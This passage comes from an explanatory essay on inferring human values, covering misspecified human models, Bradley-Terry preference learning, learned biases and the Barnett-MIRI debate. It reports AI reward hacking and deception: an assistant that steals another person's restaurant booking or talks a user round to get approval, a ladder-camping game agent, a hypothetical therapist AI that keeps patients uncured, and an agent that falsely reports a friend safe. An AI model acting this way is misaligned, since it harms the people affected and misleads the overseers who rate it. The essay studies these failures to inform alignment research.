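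The hidden bonus for entering the kitchen, which a penalty on the next step cancels, shows how a small error in the learner's assumptions can matter. Suppose the learner assumes a discount rate of 0.95, so that a reward one step later counts for 95% as much. A bonus of 950 and a later penalty of 1,000 then cancel, and the learner may settle on a reward function that includes both. If the person's rate is really 0.949, the penalty counts for only 949, and each step in the kitchen leaves a net reward of 1, as much as a cup of the right drink. With a larger bonus and penalty, a smaller error in the rate would leave the same net reward. Wrong assumptions about where actions lead have a similar effect, because the learner may then spread a reward over outcomes in proportions that do not cancel.

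The same paper proves that if behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the behaviour can change the inferred reward to almost the opposite of the true one. The resulting loss is sometimes small. With β = 1, someone who values tea 0.001 more than coffee picks tea on 50.025% of mornings, and someone with the reverse preference picks it on 49.975%. A tiny error in the record makes one look like the other, but either of them loses only 0.001 in value when served the wrong drink. The distance measure ignores how small this loss is because it rescales every reward function to the same size.

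The problem is more serious for options that people almost never take. Suppose tea is worth 0, sour milk −10 and bleach −20. The Boltzmann rule then predicts sour milk about once in 22,000 mornings and bleach about once in 485 million. A record of practical length contains neither, so it would look the same if the two values were swapped. The swap would matter once the office ran out of tea, because a system that had learned the swapped values would prefer bleach to sour milk.

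Skalse and Abate conclude that it may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee accurate inferences about real people. Their theorems concern guarantees that must hold for every possible reward function, including one with a bonus of 950 for entering the kitchen. They accept that a designer could avoid some of the results by excluding such functions in advance, as long as the true reward function is not excluded too.

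A more recent result supports their concern about new surroundings. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note that most of these likelihoods assume people are indifferent to risk. But someone choosing between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing may well gamble if she already has €1,000, and take the €50 if she has nothing. They add a function that describes this attitude to risk. Even if the designer knows the person's rewards and her complete policy, many such functions fit, and some of them mispredict her when the surroundings change. Watching her in several environments reduces the ambiguity.

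### A bound on the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the error in the likelihood by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real and assumed behaviour, and the error in the inferred reward parameters by their squared distance from the true parameters θ*.

They begin with a worst case. Take any record of continuous actions, such as steering angles. There is a possible driver whose behaviour differs from the assumed model by as little as one likes in every situation, whose likeliest actions are exactly the recorded ones, and about whom the learner is still wrong by more than half the largest possible squared distance. The proof gives the driver a sharp preference for precisely the recorded angles, so that she is far likelier to steer at 12.37 degrees than at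 12.36 or 12.38. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and they exclude her with a condition on how choices depend on θ. Roughly, if an option becomes less attractive as θ rises, it must not become more attractive again as θ rises further. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde{\theta} - \theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde{\pi})\right]$$

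Here $\tilde{\theta}$ is the inferred parameter, π* the person's real policy and $\tilde{\pi}$ the assumed one. The average on the right is over the situations the person encounters. The constant *c* is larger when her choice probabilities change more sharply with θ. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so work on better human models brings steady gains.

Suppose θ is the amount by which a worker values tea above coffee, and she picks tea with probability

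$$\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}$$

She slightly prefers coffee, with θ* = −0.2, but tea is the default, which adds 0.5 in favor of tea. She picks tea on 57% of mornings, since σ(0.3) ≈ 0.57. A learner that ignores defaults infers θ = 0.3. The divergence is only 0.03 nats. If θ can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, then *c* is about 0.07 and the bound allows a squared error of 0.88, while the actual squared error is 0.25.

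The agent serves tea, the wrong drink, but she loses only 0.2 a morning. If she had preferred coffee by more than 0.5, the pull of the default would not have hidden her preference. In a choice between two options, an error can reverse only a preference smaller than the error, so the loss cannot exceed the error.

Hong and colleagues also tested simulated biases in grid worlds and in a spacecraft-landing game, and used demonstrations by real people. Small divergences did not lead to large errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate object that the bound assumes the data single out one reward function, which they seldom do, and that its condition remains mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it. Skalse and Abate also object that two reward functions can be close in squared distance and still rank policies in opposite orders, as −0.2 and 0.3 do. This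 hardly matters in the office example, where the stakes are as small as the distance, but small errors can add up over long sequences of actions.

### Options the person never had

A Boltzmann likelihood compares what someone did with what else she could have done:

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}$$

*C* is the choice set, the options open to the person choosing. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never notices the cheaper, fuller packet beside it. If *C* contains only the packet she noticed, the likelihood of her choice is 1 for every θ, and the learner learns nothing from the purchase. If *C* contains both, the learner infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer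 peanuts.

They simulated such mistakes on four grids of 20 × 20 cells with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in her own choice set, and a robot interpreted her route using a different set. They tried five kinds of mismatch, with 24 cases of each, and compared the robot's route with the one it would have taken if it had known her choice set. The median loss was zero for all five, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did.

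Some mistakes are harmless only on average. Suppose a person would demonstrate the same route from either of two choice sets, and the robot assumes the wrong set. If each set is equally likely to be the real one, the expected loss is exactly zero, because swapping the two sets turns any loss into an equal gain. A mistake can help by making the robot more confident of something true. But the zero average relies on errors in both directions, so a designer who always assumes that people notice every available option cannot count on it.

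Losses were largest when the robot wrongly thought the best route was available to the person and also did not know about some routes that were. They reached about ten times the largest loss in cases with only one of these errors. At the extreme, the demonstrated route was the worst in the robot's list by the person's true reward, and the robot concluded that she wanted the opposite of what she actually wanted.

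Freedman and colleagues also built a case in which a person, plausibly, considers only routes that end at the goal, since "goal" suggests an end. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several and knows of a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. Because the person never considers that route, she demonstrates a long one that crosses lava. The robot assumes she rejected the safe route, and it then chooses a route worth 0.666 less than the one it would have chosen with the right choice set.

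### The Bradley-Terry rule

Developers of language models usually collect comparisons instead of demonstrations. A rater sees two answers and says which is better, and the developers convert many such choices into scores using the Bradley-Terry rule:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma(r(A) - r(B))$$

This is the Boltzmann likelihood with β = 1 and a choice set of two. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give the version for stretches of behaviour, where a stretch's score is the sum of the rewards along it. The developers adjust a neural network until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

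The rule assumes that each answer has a single score, that a rater's choice depends only on the difference between two scores, and that her mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference grows. Some of these assumptions can be tested. If raters prefer *A* to *B* by 3 to 1 and *B* to *C* by 3 to 1, they should prefer *A* to *C* by 9 to 1. Other failures are easy to miss. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. The rule fits this perfectly with a score difference of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, as if every rater leaned slightly towards short answers. A model trained on these scores will give short answers to everyone.

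The rule also assumes that raters know what they are comparing. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind describes a user who asks an assistant for a table at a fully booked restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees that she has a reservation and gives a thumbs up.

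Suppose a rater values a genuine booking at 1, no booking at 0 and a stolen one at −5. She sees only a confirmation, and 99 confirmations in 100 are genuine, so its expected value to her is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.94. If her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with that value, she will prefer the confirmation to an honest "no tables left" 72% of the time. The learned score for stealing a table is 0.94 higher than the score for honesty, when it should be 5 lower. More raters would only make the wrong figure more precise. If raters could see that the booking was stolen, fewer than 1% would choose it.

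The rater's judgement is nearly always sound in this example, and a spot check of a hundred confirmations would probably find a single bad one. But the assistant learns to steal tables whenever the restaurant is full, because stealing then scores higher than any honest option. An average error measured on past bookings, like the average in Hong and colleagues' bound, does little to predict this.

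Dragan adds a version with no break-in, in which the assistant persuades the user that she wanted to eat somewhere else. She also cites a study of tasks with known rewards, in which training on human feedback raised the evaluators' ratings but worsened actual performance.

### Mistaking a stepping stone for the goal

Even raters who see everything can mislead a learner if they judge a stretch of behaviour partly by what it leads to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, begin with the example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, an assistant should cook more vegetables, but if she chose them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

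In Marklund and colleagues' model, a rater scores a stretch of behaviour by the rewards along the way plus *V*, the reward she expects to follow from the final state. If she compares two single steps from the same starting point, the reward at the starting point cancels and her choice depends only on *V* at the two states reached. The Bradley-Terry rule has no term for expected future reward, so a learner using it treats *V* as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of this kind, the learned reward equals *V* plus a constant.

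The paper uses a three-state example to show that rewarding an agent for promising positions can be disastrous, even though one might expect it to move the agent towards the goal. The agent waits at a start, where it earns nothing. Each time it tries to leave, it has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching a stepping stone, where it loses 1. From there it can move on to the goal, which is worth 100 and sends it back to the start, or it can stay on the stone. (The paper leaves the 100s as variables.) A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Staying on the stone earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

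Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the stone +1 instead of −1. A round then appears to earn 101 in 102 steps, slightly less than 1 per step, while staying on the stone appears to earn exactly 1, so the agent stays there for good. The stone's value is almost as high as the goal's, so confusing value with reward easily produces such an error. A learned reward that weights value at a little over 2% and true reward at the rest is enough.

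The same thing has happened in a video game. To finish a level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb a ladder to fetch a key. An agent whose reward came from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Hand-written rewards can fail in the same way, as when a simulated cyclist rewarded for getting closer to its destination rode in circles.

Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state example. They expect similar trouble wherever an agent can collect high rewards only rarely but can easily stay in a state with good prospects and poor rewards. They give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for people with obsessive habits. If it learned from transcripts in which short periods of resisting the habit scored well, it might keep patients at that stage, because a cured patient would stop coming and it would get no more reward.

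Rewarding intermediate steps is harmless if a later penalty cancels the reward, as with the kitchen bonus. Ordinary comparisons don't guarantee that the learned reward will cancel in this way. Van Roy describes a repair that puts prospects into the likelihood and learns both *r* and *V* from the choices. It requires longer stretches of behaviour or knowledge of how the environment works, since only *V* can be learned from one-step comparisons. It also assumes that raters judge prospects according to the formula.

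### How small is small enough?

Suppose the learned reward is never wrong by more than δ in any state that the agent can reach. The learned reward can then make the best policy look worse by at most δ per step, and a worse policy look better by at most δ. If $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy that the agent chooses, π* the best one, and $\bar{r}$ the true average reward per step, then

$$\bar{r}(\hat{\pi}) \ge \bar{r}(\pi^*) - 2\delta$$

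In the stepping-stone example, δ is 2 and the loss is 0.97 + 1 = 1.97, within the limit of 4. The error is small compared with a goal worth 100 but large compared with the 0.97 per step the agent could have earned.

Russell's claim that people would lose at most 0.1% of the possible benefit from a utility function 0.1% off is roughly right if the error in every reachable state is 0.1% of what the best policy earns on average. It can fail if the error is 0.1% of the range of rewards. If the goal is worth 2,000 and the agent reaches the stone once in 2,000 tries, the same error of 2 is 0.1% of that range, but the agent still ends up with the worst possible result instead of earning about 1 per step. Keeping the error to 0.1% of average earnings is much harder, especially if good outcomes are rare and valuable.

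The bound depends on the largest error among the states the agent can reach, not on the average error in the training data. Records of human behaviour contain little about states that people avoid or have never thought of. Dragan traces the danger to differences between training and use, such as longer horizons, new actions and new information. In her example, a little persuasion may earn good ratings during training, so the reward model never learns that a lot of it is bad.

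Designers can limit the largest error by restricting what the agent can do. As long as the office agent with rule B can only choose between tea and coffee, the worst it can do is give the worker one bad drink each morning. If it could also sign the building's supply contracts, the same likelihood could lead to far more harm. Dragan also recommends that the agent keep a range of possible reward functions, as Alice's robot does, but she adds that this does not help if the feedback is systematically biased.

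## Whether the likelihood can itself be learned

Designers who worry about writing a wrong likelihood might try to avoid writing one. Machine learning has already replaced hand-written rules for recognizing faces and translating sentences. Perhaps a system could also learn how people turn wants into actions, from the same records it uses to learn what they want.

### Learning mistakes and goals together

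Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this on simulated people. Their motivating example is a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People tend to underestimate how long work will take, so she probably wanted to finish sooner. A likelihood that allows only for random mistakes doesn't distinguish this explanation from the opposite one, in which she overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias may be worse. A learner that attributed her behaviour to a craving for immediate rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

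So they left the bias open and trained a neural network to act as the planner, Armstrong and Mindermann's name for everything that turns wants into behaviour. The network takes a map of a small grid and the reward for each cell, and returns the probability of each move from each cell. Its layers are modelled on value iteration, an algorithm that finds the best moves by repeatedly updating each cell's value using the values of the cells around it. Training can either adjust the network to reproduce the observed moves while the rewards stay fixed, which gives a planner, or adjust the rewards while the network stays fixed, which gives a goal.

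Learning the planner and the reward together from a random start fails for the reason shown in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans the same way in similar surroundings, so that thousands of grids can inform a single planner. That assumption still allows for someone who wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible on every grid. They need one more assumption, and they tried two candidates.

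The first assumption is that the designer already knows the person's goal on some of the grids. The network learns the planner from 7,000 grids with known rewards, and the designer then freezes the planner and infers the rewards on 1,000 others. The second assumption is that the person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a perfect planner on 7,000 simulated grids. The designer uses it to make a first guess at the rewards on 8,000 real ones, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's moves.

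The grids had 14 × 14 cells, seven of them with a reward or a penalty, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. The six simulated people were a perfect planner, one who sees only nearby rewards, one who is too confident that moves will succeed, one who is not confident enough, and two who overvalue immediate rewards. One of these two gives in to a small reward on the way to a large one, and the other foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route around it. Each of the six also had a noisy version. Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning perfectly with the rewards it inferred and comparing the true reward this earned with the maximum possible.

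| Method | Share of maximum reward, average of all 12 people | Share of maximum reward, perfect planner | Perfect planner's moves predicted on new grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes a perfect planner | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network assumes a Boltzmann planner | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned planner, some goals known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner and goals, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
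| Learned planner and goals, random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact calculation instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either standard model. Shah and colleagues were still pessimistic, because a network only approximates planning, and with a perfect planner to learn from, the exact calculation did over nine points better than any network. They concluded that approximating planning hurts performance more than learning the biases helps. Learning looks better in the averages than that conclusion suggests, because the exact calculation does very badly when people are noisy. It earned 8.7% with the noisy version of the perfect planner, while the two learned planners earned over 91%.

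The fifth row matters most for the argument about data. Without a second assumption, the network predicted the perfect planner's moves better than any other method, but the goals it inferred were close to worthless. The exact calculation predicted moves least accurately but inferred goals most accurately. Prediction accuracy is modest throughout, partly because a cell often has several equally good moves. The online post *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward* warns that an agent with a fixed human model may even behave worse as it gets better at predicting people.

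### What the two assumptions ask of the designer

In an interview with Daniel Filan about the paper, Shah said that he could not write down formally what it means to plan "the same way" on different grids. A planner that follows a different rule on each grid is technically still one planner, so the method relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. Filan also asked why the assumption that people are nearly optimal entered only as a starting point for training, since its strength would then depend on the length of training and the size of each step. Shah answered that it was the first approach that occurred to him and that it worked reasonably well. The length of training therefore partly determines how much of a person's behaviour the learner treats as a mistake. This is a normative assumption, and few designers would think to look for it among the training settings.

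Like rule A, the near-optimal version would infer the wrong preference for the worker in rule B who wants coffee, because it assumes that people mostly get what they want.

Knowing some of the goals looks safer, and it is sometimes possible. Filan mentioned a technique from economics, in which researchers pay participants in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so to anyone who maximizes expected utility they are worth exactly twice as much as one. The office designer could do something similar. Suppose she pays 40 workers a generous sum for every coffee they end up with, watches each of them for 25 mornings, and finds that they take the default tea on 100 mornings out of 1,000. She now has a measured figure, 10%, to replace the 0.70 in rule B. For the worker with 70 teas in 100 mornings, the odds become

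$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.10}\right)^{70} \times \left(\frac{0.05}{0.90}\right)^{30} \approx 6 \times 10^{30}$$

to 1 for tea, where rule B gave about 10¹⁴ to 1 for coffee. But people who are paid for coffee remember to ask for it. If unpaid workers really do accept the default 70% of the time, the measured rule is wrong about them, and the designer can't find this out from their records unless she knows what they want. Shah and colleagues call the assumption that people plan alike across tasks strong, because people may well have different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

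Shah has since told Filan that he no longer agrees with the project's motivation, which was that a superintelligent system would be an expected utility maximizer that needs the right utility function. He also mostly agreed with Filan that the Boltzmann rule is a reasonable default when people's biases are unknown, though he expected it to go wrong where people make the same mistake every time.

### Learning what operators mean

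Another proposal is for people to teach the interpretation by example. Soares describes a "do what I mean" system that identifies the part of its world model that represents its operator, applies explicit rules to extract the operator's preferences from that part, and rates outcomes by those preferences. These rules serve as a likelihood. In what he calls a doubly indirect approach, programmers hand-code a system that learns from labelled data how to extract preferences, instead of writing the rules themselves. The system then uses what it has learned to infer what the operators intend.

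Soares offers this only as a possibility. He thinks it might work if researchers first identified a wide space of procedures for pursuing goals, within which a system could learn a particular one. He expects this approach to require a high degree of corrigibility and caution under uncertainty.

An office version would use records of what workers said and did, each labelled with what the worker really wanted. The system might learn something else that fits the labels. Soares retells an old story about a program that was meant to spot tanks hidden among trees. The photographs with tanks came from one day and those without from another, so the program learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Similarly, if none of the labelled workers had a boss who sells coffee, "take people at their word" fits the labels as well as any subtler rule. Soares would like the system to notice when its examples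 leave a question open, and ask. To do this well, it would need some sense of which questions matter. He imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and asks whether happy-looking figures need brains only long after its programmers have lost interest.

### The regress

Labels are evidence as well, and a system needs a rule for reading them. Suppose the designer has a pool of likelihoods *L* and lets the agent learn which is right along with the goal:

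$$P(U, L \mid e) \propto P(e \mid U, L)\; P(U)\; P(L)$$

The designer can't use the evidence *e* to choose between rule B and its swapped version, so she adds labelled examples. To learn *L* from these, she needs a further rule that gives the probability of each label if *L* is right. If she wants to learn that rule too, she needs examples of good and bad labelling, and a rule for interpreting those. To learn the rule at any level, she has to write the one above it.

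Predicting people better won't solve this problem. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that training a model of people for predictive power alone will not locate their values, which appear only in a narrow range of abstraction levels between biology and population statistics.

However, a regress is harmless if each level requires less specification than the one below it, because the designer can stop once the requirement is small enough to meet. In the office example, the requirement does shrink. The rankings of ten drinks by a thousand people took about 22,000 binary digits, Rule B takes two numbers, and the assumption that excludes its swapped version takes one binary digit.

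It is possible to say fairly exactly what else is needed at the top. Suppose half the workers want tea and half want coffee, and the designer has three signs of what each of them wants: which drink she finishes, what she says in an interview, and what her closest colleague says about her. Each sign is right at some fixed rate $a_i$, whichever drink she wants, and the designer knows none of the rates. Write $\varepsilon_i = 2a_i - 1$. If the errors are independent, signs *i* and *j* agree on a fraction

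$$\frac{1 + \varepsilon_i \varepsilon_j}{2}$$

of the workers, and the designer can count agreements without knowing what anybody wants. Say the finished drink is right 90% of the time, the interview 80% and the colleague 70%. Then the drink agrees with the interview for 74% of workers and with the colleague for 66%, while the interview and the colleague agree for 62%. Working backwards,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{drink}}^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

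so the finished drink is right either 90% or 10% of the time. The other two rates follow, as 80% and 70% or as 20% and 30%. Data have supplied everything except one binary digit, which says whether these signs point towards what people want or away from it. Nearly anybody would be happy to supply that.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, which is much harder to justify. Suppose the colleague mostly repeats what the worker tells people, so that the interview and the colleague agree for 80% of workers instead of 62%, although each is still right as often as before. The same formulas then estimate the accuracy of the finished drink at 75%, the interview at 97% and the colleague at 82%. The most accurate of the three signs now appears to be the least accurate, because the formulas count agreement on shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. A fourth sign would usually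 reveal that something was wrong, unless it shared the mistakes too.

So what must be specified does get shorter, and in the office it shrinks to almost nothing. But an error near the top affects every worker, while an error in one person's ranking of drinks would have affected only her. An error near the top is also harder to catch. Shah rightly pointed out to Filan that all learning rests on some such assumption, since nothing rules out an invisible evil god who turns off the sun tomorrow. But anyone who wrongly assumes that the sun will rise finds out in the morning, whereas someone who wrongly assumes that interviews and colleagues err independently may keep serving the wrong drink without ever seeing a failed prediction.

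### Language models as human models

People have written down many of their shared assumptions about wants and mistakes in novels, advice columns, complaints and court judgments. A language model, which is trained to predict text from a large collection of it, has learned much of this. The designer could describe the office to the model, ask how often somebody who wants coffee would put up with tea as the default, and use the answer in place of the 0.70 in rule B. She could also ask what a new employee probably wants, before there is any record, and use that as the prior.

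This avoids the label swap, which records of choices can't do. For the office agent, "wants tea" was only a name for the utility function that gives tea a 1. In English the phrase already has a use, and people who want tea in that sense usually take it when somebody offers. The normative assumptions come with the vocabulary, so nobody has to list them. This is probably the best reason to think the regress can stop at a point that takes little work to specify.

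The designer inherits any mistakes the writers share. A language model learns from what people say about wanting, much of which is polite, flattering or conventional. Its output is therefore less like new evidence of what the worker wants than like the colleague who repeats what she tells everybody. If developers also trained the model on ratings, it has picked up the raters' habits too. Laidlaw and colleagues' plan to have a language model play the user would share this weakness.

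### Barnett's argument

In October 2023, Matthew Barnett started a long dispute about how much this had already achieved. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett 2023) considers the task of specifying a function that rates how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would. MIRI's researchers had presented this task as hard. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what users meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett concluded that GPT-4 was probably on the way to an "adequate" solution, meaning one about as good as humans. He thought people would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as the function.

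He distinguished this from the claim that GPT-4 understands human values. A system might understand them and still lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 gave its judgements openly, in a form that others could use. He also did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

In Barnett's account, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger reply that knowing human judgements was never the hard part, because a superintelligent machine would of course know what people want. The difficulty, in their view, is making it care. Soares has written that most of the problem seems to him to be "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and choosing the target a smaller part.

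Barnett thinks this rewrites history. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. He also said that the critical work lay mostly in designing a good value learning process and in connecting it properly to the part of the system that acts. Barnett claims progress on one of these two hard problems. Bensinger granted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI systems to handle language so well so early.

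A year later Barnett had not changed his mind, but he admitted that careless wording had led readers to think he was accusing MIRI of predicting machines that don't understand people. He said his point was about behavior. Language models usually carry out instructions as their users intend, whereas the old thought experiments imagined systems that followed a flawed goal to its literal extreme. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that their critics have no standard argument to answer, and turn to Yudkowsky and Soares, who had just published a book. *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the book's website (If Anyone Builds It), allows that humanlike concepts might get tangled up in whatever drives an AI system. But it adds that most ways of getting something people care about into a system's preferences still end badly, because "Caring in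 exactly the right way is a narrow target."

Whether a language model's verdicts could serve as the utility function, or as the rule for interpreting evidence about it, matters more here than who said what in 2017. The objection that a system may understand human values without caring about them is much weaker for a formal value learner. The formula for Dewey's agent includes a posterior over goals, and the agent pursues whatever the designer puts there. If Barnett is right, the designer can now use a language model's verdicts to fill in that term. Trained networks have no such term, so for their developers Barnett may be right that human values can now be specified, and his critics may be right that getting a system to care about them is still a problem.

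A learned likelihood would still have to remain reliable when an agent optimizes it, and judging as well as a person may not be enough. A judge with human ability knows only what the report contains, like the user whose assistant stole a restaurant booking. In an example from Soares, an operator's friend has to go into hiding. If the system abandons him somewhere dangerous, spends the money it saved on the operator and reports that he is safe, the judge will approve. A more intelligent judge may do no better if the truth isn't in the report.

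The agent also searches for plans that the judge will approve. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. Someone who proposes five harmful plans has about a 1 in 200 chance of getting one approved, while an agent that tries 10,000 is almost certain to. Models have become far more capable since 2023, which improves the judge but also the search.

Barnett would answer that a standard above human judgement is unreasonable, and that MIRI's writing didn't demand one. He cites Yudkowsky's essay about a man who wishes for his mother to be farther from a burning building, and gets his wish when an explosion throws her out. Barnett reads the wish as leaving out only judgements the man could already make himself, which is a fair reading of the essay. But the man would have judged a single outcome that he could see, while an agent's utility function has to rank every outcome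 the agent can bring about, including bad ones that look fine to him.

### Inferring values from other values

Many of those outcomes have never come up, so no record contains anyone's choices about them, and text may contain little about them. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem. He gives the example of a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never had to run from one, so nothing he has done shows that he would mind it. Music services predict what people will like by comparing them with similar listeners, but he doubts that such statistics will work for highly personal situations, and they can't work for unprecedented ones.

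People manage it all the same. De Font-Reaulx knows almost nothing about Emmanuel Macron's cousin and is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because it would threaten health and safety, which the cousin presumably values. He proposes that machines do likewise, and infer some of a person's values from others. If *r(o)* is the value that an outcome *o* has for its own sake, its total value is

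$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $\text{Impact}(o, x)$ is how much better or worse the person expects things to go with respect to *x* if *o* happens than if it doesn't.

His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose that flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it 0, that she puts her risk at 10% without the vaccine and 4% with it, and that the sore arm is worth −2. The vaccine is then worth −2 + (0.10 − 0.04) × 100 = 4, so she gets it. An observer who knows the risks and the sore arm, but not how she feels about flu, can infer from her choice that avoiding flu is worth more than 33 to her. The observer can then predict how she would feel about measures that nobody has offered her. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might instead infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. An assistant that believed this could keep booking her appointments,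 and would not know that she'd welcome a mask.

De Font-Reaulx blames the habit of representing values as a utility function, which can record that Miriam values the vaccine but not that she values it because of the flu. Restoring this lost information would help with the confusion of means and ends that misled the agent on the stepping stone. He offers no experiment, so it is unclear how well a machine could recover such reasons from real people's behavior.

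The structure does not remove the need for a likelihood. The observer has to know what Miriam believes about vaccines and assume that she weighs consequences roughly as the formula says. If her employer requires the vaccine, she may get it while caring very little about flu. The formula also does not rule out that Miriam wants the flu and always chooses what she wants least. De Font-Reaulx takes for granted, as anyone would, that she is trying to get what she wants.

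At the end, de Font-Reaulx raises a question that even a correct structure leaves open. Suppose someone likes to smoke only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. An agent that has worked out his reasons will know that he wants a cigarette, and that he wouldn't want one if he knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx does not say whether the agent should help the smoker get one.
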